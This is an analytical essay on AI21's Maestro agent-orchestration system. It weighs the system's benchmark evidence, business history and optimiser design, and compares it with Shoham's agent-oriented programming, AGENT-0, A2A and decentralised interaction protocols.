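The 91.9% score is also lower than one might expect from the formula. If retries are independent, a checker that catches only half of the errors is enough to raise accuracy from 85% to 91.9%. IFEval should be nearly ideal for checking, since code can verify the answers. Either Maestro's checks missed many errors that a program would have caught, or GPT-4o kept failing the same prompts until the budget ran out. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

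Learn Prompting also relayed results on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that require combining information from several documents. Maestro scored 75%, OpenAI's Assistants API 69%, and a ReAct agent built with the LlamaIndex toolkit 59%. These comparisons are better because the other two were working systems, but they are hard to interpret without knowing which model each system ran on and how much computing it used.

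AI21 also built its own test set from customer data to measure how well systems meet requirements. This test set is more relevant to businesses than a benchmark that tests comma use, but outsiders can't inspect it. The baseline was a single LLM call. Belfer acknowledged that Maestro took more time and money than the baseline, but didn't say how much more.

Some of Maestro's gain could come simply from making more attempts. A fair comparison would let GPT-4o make as many attempts as Maestro and have a simple checker pick one. If Maestro still scored higher, the remaining gain would come from its planner and engine. Neither AI21's launch announcement nor Belfer's talk includes this comparison or gives the budget or delay behind each score.

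IFEval and the requirement tests also score a single piece of text. They barely test Shoham's main worry about agents, which is what happens over many steps when the agent can issue refunds or delete files.

The later results come from longer tasks. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), AI21 reported resolving 60.9% of the issues in SWE-rebench, another test of fixing software issues, and presented it as a new record. Its agents reversed the usual order by writing a trial solution first and using it to decide which parts of the code to read more closely. They also made several attempts in parallel.

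On DeepResearch Bench II, which grades research reports on 132 tasks against 9,430 criteria written by experts, AI21 took the reports of the agents ranked 7th to 13th and merged them in pairs until one remained. None of the agents had scored above 45, and the merged reports scored 64.38, the top result. This is strong evidence that combining agents can beat improving one of them. It is weaker evidence about checking, because the benchmark puts a lot of weight on how many relevant facts a report contains, and merging seven reports naturally collects facts. Merging may also collect false statements, and it requires paying for all seven reports.

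Nobody outside AI21 seems to have published a test of Maestro as customers use it. The public benchmarks are the best evidence so far, and they provide stronger support for parallel attempts and recombination than for the planner.

### From checking answers to choosing agents

By spring 2026 AI21 was describing Maestro as a tool for agent optimisation. A company that builds an agent has to pick a model for each step, the tools, the number of parallel attempts, and how often to criticise and repair a draft. Choosing among five models at each of four steps already gives 625 combinations, and running each on 100 tasks would take 62,500 runs. Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff* explained that Maestro learns to predict each configuration's cost and probability of success, then runs simulations to find the best one.

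Which configuration is best depends on the customer. Plushcap notes that Maestro shows the whole Pareto frontier, meaning the configurations that no other configuration beats on quality, cost and speed all at once. A bank might pay for the most accurate one, while a shop answering routine questions might choose one that is slightly less accurate and much cheaper. AI21 demonstrated the frontier on two research benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus and the first Deep Research Bench.

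This builds on the 2025 product. The execution engine that Belfer described already estimated cost, delay and success for each route through a task, and AI21 has extended the idea from one task to the design of the whole agent. But the emphasis has moved. In June 2026 the company was promoting a router that cuts wasted spending on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, arguing that AI leaders were turning their attention from quality to cost. Shoham's original complaint was that agents are wrong too often, and a router that saves money while keeping quality the same does not address it.

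In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Karne, Xie and colleagues also ask how developers should divide models, tools and budget among the stages of an agent's work.

An optimiser depends on its checker even more than a single task does. If the checker scores tidy code above working code, the search will find the configuration that writes the tidiest code. Luck can also inflate the best score. If all 625 configurations had a true success rate of 80%, and each was tested independently on 100 tasks, the top one would probably score about 91%. A buyer should therefore test the recommended configuration on fresh tasks before believing the predicted success rate.

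### What the layoffs and contracts show

AI21 dismissed most of its staff in May 2026. At the same time, it stopped selling its language models on their own because it had concluded that they didn't bring in enough sustainable revenue. Talks about a sale to Nebius, a cloud computing company, had collapsed. Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul* reported that AI21 had nevertheless signed Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with customers including Nebius, and a partnership with the website builder Wix.

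The Nebius contract is weak evidence of whether Maestro works, because much of the money may have been for AI21's engineers. Sources told CTech that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for them and that many were expected to move there. AI21 denied that it had been sold and described the deal as a commercial partnership. Wix is slightly better evidence, because its chief executive praised Maestro in the launch announcement and the company was still interested 14 months later.

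The layoffs are weak evidence against Maestro's design. CTech blamed them largely on AI21's attempt to run too many product lines, including the writing assistant Wordtune, against rivals with far more money. Industry estimates put AI21's revenue below $50 million a year for several years, while Cohere and Mistral reached annual rates of about $200 million and $400 million. Maestro can't explain most of that history because it began in early access and became generally available on Amazon's private cloud only on 1 December 2025, according to AI21 Labs' *AI21 Launches Maestro on Amazon VPC* (2025), less than six months before the layoffs.

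Shoham and Goshen described the parting from Shashua as healthy in Gilad's November 2026 interview for Globes. The headline was about going through five stages of grief in an hour. By Gilad's count, AI21 had changed its business focus four times. Nvidia's enthusiasm for the new product is good for AI21, but Nvidia is also one of its investors.

Renewals would be better evidence than new contracts, since a customer who renews after a year of use has presumably found the product worthwhile. But the customer may have renewed because the router cut its bill, and its agents may still be making as many mistakes as before.

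## How much of Maestro comes from Shoham's agent-oriented programming of the 1990s?

Maestro probably takes very little from agent-oriented programming (AOP), at least directly. Shoham coined the term in 1989, 36 years before AI21 launched Maestro. His July 2025 Calcalist essay and April 2026 CTech interview discuss Maestro without mentioning AOP. The chapter list for the This Week in Startups podcast episode *Orchestrating Smarter AI Systems with AI21 Labs' Yoav Shoham* (2025) has entries on the "seductive term 'agent'" and on shared semantics between agents, but none on AOP.

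Shoham told CTech that AI21 began with a thesis about deep statistical learning and only later understood that language models were necessary but not sufficient. By that account, he came to orchestration because language models made mistakes, rather than to revive an old design. The MRKL architecture of 2022 is a much closer ancestor of Maestro. His older ideas are easier to recognise in his comments on agents that work for different companies.

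### What counted as an agent in 1993

In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) defined an agent as anything whose state a programmer chooses to describe in terms of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. A "belief" can be as simple as a database entry for a flight's departure time. Even a light switch could be described as an agent that passes current whenever it believes people want it to. Shoham thought this description was coherent but useless, because everyone already understands light switches. To justify a word like "belief", he wanted a precise theory of it, a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory, and some real use for the theory in designing or analysing the machine.

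AOP is a specialised form of object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of modules that send each other messages. Ordinarily the programmer can put anything into a module's state or its messages. In AOP the state consists of the mental components, and the messages have types such as informing, requesting, offering and promising. Shoham took these types from speech act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by speaking. He also placed four conditions on an agent's state:

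- Its beliefs don't contradict each other, and neither do its commitments.
- It acts in good faith, committing only to what it believes it can do and will do.
- It is aware of its own commitments, though not necessarily of those that others have made to it.
- Its beliefs persist until it learns a contrary fact. Its commitments persist until the other party releases it or it finds that it can't fulfil them.

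The good-faith condition can be written as

OBL(*a*, *b*, φ) → B(*a*, ABLE(*a*, φ) ∧ φ).

If agent *a* is obligated to agent *b* to make φ true, then *a* believes that it can do so and that φ will be true. Shoham defined a decision as an obligation to oneself, OBL(*a*, *a*, φ). Only the agent owed an obligation can cancel it, so an agent can change its own decision but can't cancel a promise to another agent.

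### How AGENT-0 handled a booking

AGENT-0, the first language for writing such agents, was deliberately simple. At regular intervals, its interpreter reads new messages, updates the agent's beliefs and commitments, and then carries out any commitments that are due.

The programmer supplies the agent's capabilities and initial beliefs, along with rules for making commitments. Each rule has a condition on the incoming messages, a condition on the agent's current state, and a list of actions to commit to. Shoham's example, adapted from the computer scientist John McCarthy, is an airline clerk that may be a program. A passenger asks for a seat on Flight 293 from San Francisco to New York, and the relevant rule works roughly like this:

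- The message condition is that a customer has requested a boarding pass for a particular flight.
- The state condition is that the flight has a seat left and that the clerk hasn't already promised this passenger a pass for a flight at that time.
- If both hold, the clerk commits to the customer to issue the pass, and commits to itself to reduce the seat count by one.

Before adding these commitments, the interpreter also checks that the agent is capable of each action and hasn't committed to refrain from it. It checks an action's preconditions again just before carrying it out. If a change in the agent's beliefs has made the action impossible, the interpreter drops the commitment. Shoham recommended informing the other party when this happens, but AGENT-0 didn't enforce it.

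In the story, the passenger then asks for a second seat, on Flight 441 at noon the same day. The clerk replies that it isn't allowed to double-book a passenger. The passenger tells it to get permission, so the clerk asks its supervisor, who refuses. This is a good pattern for an agent with limited authority. A refund agent, for example, could ask a manager before paying out more than its limit.

The sample program leaves out the supervisor. Its rule also looks only for another flight at the same time, so it would accept the noon flight as well as the one at 10:00. Shoham said he had simplified the program, so this isn't much of a criticism of him. But it illustrates a weakness of both hand-written rules and Maestro's requirements: the system checks only what somebody thought to write down.

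### AGENT-0 and Maestro compared

| | AGENT-0 | Maestro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit state | Beliefs, commitments and capabilities | The plan, its dependencies, cost estimates and scores |
| Typed instructions | Inform, request, cancel a request | Context, task, requirements |
| Main check | Before making a commitment, and again before acting | After drafting an output |
| Method of checking | Exact matching against databases | Ordinary code or an LLM judge |
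| Planning | None | A planner that can revise its plan |
| Source of the rules | A programmer | The user states requirements, and the planner works out the steps |

The similarities in the first two rows are weak evidence that Maestro came from agent-oriented programming, because much software keeps explicit state and separates different kinds of instruction. The similarity in checking is more interesting, but the two systems check at different points. AGENT-0 checks whether the agent can do a job before accepting it, whereas Maestro accepts the job, tries it, and may return an output that failed its checks. Maestro's closest equivalent to the good-faith condition is the engine's estimate of how likely each route is to succeed. AGENT-0 had no probabilities, though Shoham listed them among the extensions he was considering.

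AGENT-0's checks were exact because its language was restricted. A stated fact couldn't contain "and" or "or", so the interpreter could find any contradiction in at most one pass through the database. Maestro accepts requirements in ordinary English, which makes it much more useful but makes its checks less exact.

Planning is the largest difference. An AGENT-0 agent could commit only to actions it could execute directly. It could promise a boarding pass, but it couldn't promise to get someone to New York as cheaply as possible and then work out how. Becky Thomas, a member of Shoham's research group, designed a later AOP language, PLACA, which added intending and planning (Shoham, *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*). Maestro resembles PLACA more than AGENT-0 in this respect, although many other AI researchers were also working on planning at the time.

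AGENT-0's agents were also, in Shoham's words, "completely gullible". They accepted any fact another agent sent them and discarded whatever belief it contradicted. He wrote that AOP would eventually need a theory of authority to settle which information to believe. The interpreter reduced the danger by letting an agent inform others only of things it believed itself, but an agent dealing with strangers' software doesn't have that protection.

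Maestro also seems to lack the most distinctive idea in AOP, a commitment to a particular party that lasts over time, which AI21 could usefully borrow. A Maestro requirement applies to the output of one run. If a support agent promises a customer on Monday that she will get a refund by Thursday, the system needs a record of that promise after the conversation ends. Dignum and Dignum (2025) make the same criticism of LLM agents generally in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, writing that such agents typically have no explicit internal state or mechanism for commitments, so people have to infer an agent's intentions from its behaviour.

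### Agents that work for someone else

Shoham's complaint about the word "agent" has changed little. In 1993 he wrote that people used it in so many ways that it had become meaningless without reference to a particular notion of agenthood. In July 2025 he warned that the term would lose its meaning before the technology matured. But his remedy has changed. Under his 1993 definition, a seller could truthfully call a light switch an agent. His 2025 questions about autonomy and safeguards are more useful to a buyer because they concern what the product does.

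The other continuity is in his criticism of Agent-to-Agent (A2A), the protocol Google introduced in 2025. *From Glue-Code to Protocols* (2025) explains that a "client" agent sends a task to a "remote" agent, which carries it out and returns the result. Agents list their capabilities on Agent Cards and can work together without access to each other's internals. For example, a hiring manager's agent could delegate interview scheduling to one agent and background checks to another.

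Shoham objected that A2A specifies how agents exchange messages but not what the messages mean. In his MIT Technology Review essay, he gave the example of an agent that offers "wind conditions", leaving another agent to guess whether this will help it assess the weather on a flight route.

AGENT-0 solved only half of this problem. It defined what it means to inform or to request, but programmers still chose their own names for facts and actions, so two agents could cooperate only if their programmers had agreed on a vocabulary. LLMs make the other half easier, since an agent can ask whether the wind readings are for the ground or for cruising altitude. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică et al., 2025) says that LLM agents can clarify meaning as they go, but that natural language brings back the ambiguity that formal languages were meant to remove.

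Dignum and Dignum give a good example of that ambiguity. Someone who wants to avoid a visitor has his agent ask the host's agent when the visitor arrives. He wants the host's agent to look up the time if it has it, but not to ask the visitor on his behalf, which would be embarrassing. An LLM agent might do either. In AGENT-0, a query is a request to pass on a fact if the other agent already believes it, so it can't be read as a request to ask the visitor.

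Shoham's other objection to A2A is about incentives, a problem that better language won't solve. Suppose a traveller's agent asks for quotes from the agent of a travel agency that favours one airline. Every quote may be accurate and clear, and the traveller may still overpay because the agency left out a cheaper flight. AGENT-0's honesty rule wouldn't help either. Shoham thinks such agents need contracts, payments or game-theoretic mechanisms, meaning rules under which each side does best for itself by behaving well.

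For example, the airline might give the agency $40 for every booking on a flight that costs $100 more than the cheapest one. If the traveller pays the agency a share of any saving, the agency earns more by recommending the cheaper flight only if that share is above 40%. A share of 50% would be enough, and the traveller would still be $50 better off. But the traveller's agent needs a trustworthy price to measure the saving against, or the agency can inflate the saving.

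This concern doesn't come from AOP. In 1993 Shoham deliberately left motivation out of an agent's state and assumed only that its beliefs, commitments and capabilities were consistent. He mentioned game theory as a direction for later work. His research with Moshe Tennenholtz on "social laws" for artificial agents, from about the same time, is more relevant. They looked for rules that would prevent chaos while leaving each agent enough freedom, much as traffic laws do. But a social law assumes that agents will obey it, and a travel agency may disobey it to earn a commission.

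Both objections still seem relevant. A2A moved to the Linux Foundation before Shoham's July essays, according to This Week in Startups' *Multi-Agent AI, Open Protocols & Startup Acceleration with Saurabh Tiwary* (2025), but the move affects who governs the protocol, not what a message means. A year later, *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) still described A2A as the layer for communication and delegation between agents, while MCP, a protocol from Anthropic, mainly gives them access to tools and data. Companies are working on the gap. Salesforce's *The A2A Semantic Layer* describes how the company's researchers stress-test negotiations between agents from different organisations, such as a shopper's agent returning goods to a retailer, to find out how they fail and to build protocols people can trust.

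MIT Media Lab's *intelligence is in the interaction* suggests that better coordination can help even when incentives stay the same. In its experiment, agents fished from a shared stock, as people do in the simulation game Fishbanks. Both groups of agents soon overfished, and the stock fell below 200. With A2A it stayed at 29, whereas with the lab's own protocol, REP, it recovered to 701. The lab has an interest in REP doing well, but the difference is large. Still, the agents all stood to benefit if the stock recovered. The travel agency gains from the traveller's loss, and coordination alone won't remove that conflict of interest.

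### Are LLM agents reinventing old research?

Botti, a researcher in Shoham's old field, argued in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) that "agentic AI" is often just a buzzword for AI agents and "multiagentic AI" for multiagent systems. He wants developers to use the existing terms and draw on decades of work on negotiation, trust and coordination. *The Ann Arbor Architecture* (2025) revives the term "agent-oriented programming" as the name for a formal way to program language models.

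Dignum and Dignum compared ten established multiagent concepts with current practice. They found that negotiation and reputation are absent from LLM agents and that incentive design is rarely applied. They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using LLMs for specific parts. The LLM would always produce some result, and the agent would check whether it is the expected one. This design is close to what Shoham wants from an AI system. They also concede that their community failed to communicate its work.

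At least one old question has clearly returned. In the mid-1990s, Shoham and Tennenholtz studied how conventions emerge among agents without anyone imposing them. Bădică and colleagues describe recent experiments in which groups of LLM agents developed shared naming conventions just by interacting. In these experiments, once a small, committed minority reached a critical size, it could overturn a convention.

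But Bădică and colleagues see this as more than reinvention, and call it "building a new kind of wheel". The old systems were predictable, but people had to enter their knowledge by hand, and the systems failed when a request fell outside it. LLM agents handle unfamiliar requests far better but are harder to verify. They also have the opposite fault to AGENT-0 agents, which adopted any fact they received and kept it until they learned a contrary one. An LLM loses a fact given in a prompt when the session ends, unless other software stores it.

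I think this is the fairer view of the technology, but it leaves the old work on incentives and commitments as relevant as ever.

Chopra and Singh (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs Interaction-Oriented Programming*, want to take the field in a different direction from Maestro. They object that today's "multiagent" frameworks are mostly centrally run workflows, whereas real agents represent different people or companies, each making its own decisions. Their slides therefore call for systems that are "Decentralized, not orchestrated". They want the programmer to specify the interaction and let each party build its own agent to fit.

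Their example is a sale involving a buyer, a seller and a bank. Once the seller makes an offer, the buyer can accept it, the buyer can instruct the bank to pay, and the seller can ship the goods, in any order. The bank can transfer money only after the buyer instructs it to, and the seller can't both ship and refund. These few constraints allow 658 sequences of sending and receiving messages, far more than anyone would want to write out as a workflow. The protocol also states commitments. If the buyer pays in time, the seller must ship by a deadline, and a seller who misses it owes a refund.

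Chopra and Singh define these commitments by the messages that agents exchange. They criticise older agent languages in which a promise means that the speaker intends to keep it, because outsiders can't inspect an agent's intentions and so can't tell whether it is complying. The same criticism applies to AOP's good-faith condition, which depends on what an agent believes rather than on something both sides can see, such as a missed shipment.

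Their approach conflicts with Shoham's less than the slogan suggests. A retailer that owns all the components of its support system can reasonably let Maestro orchestrate them. When that system deals with a supplier's agent, neither company will want the other's orchestrator in charge, so a protocol with explicit commitments makes more sense. Such a protocol would show whether the travel agency honoured its quote, though the agency could still fail to mention a cheaper flight.
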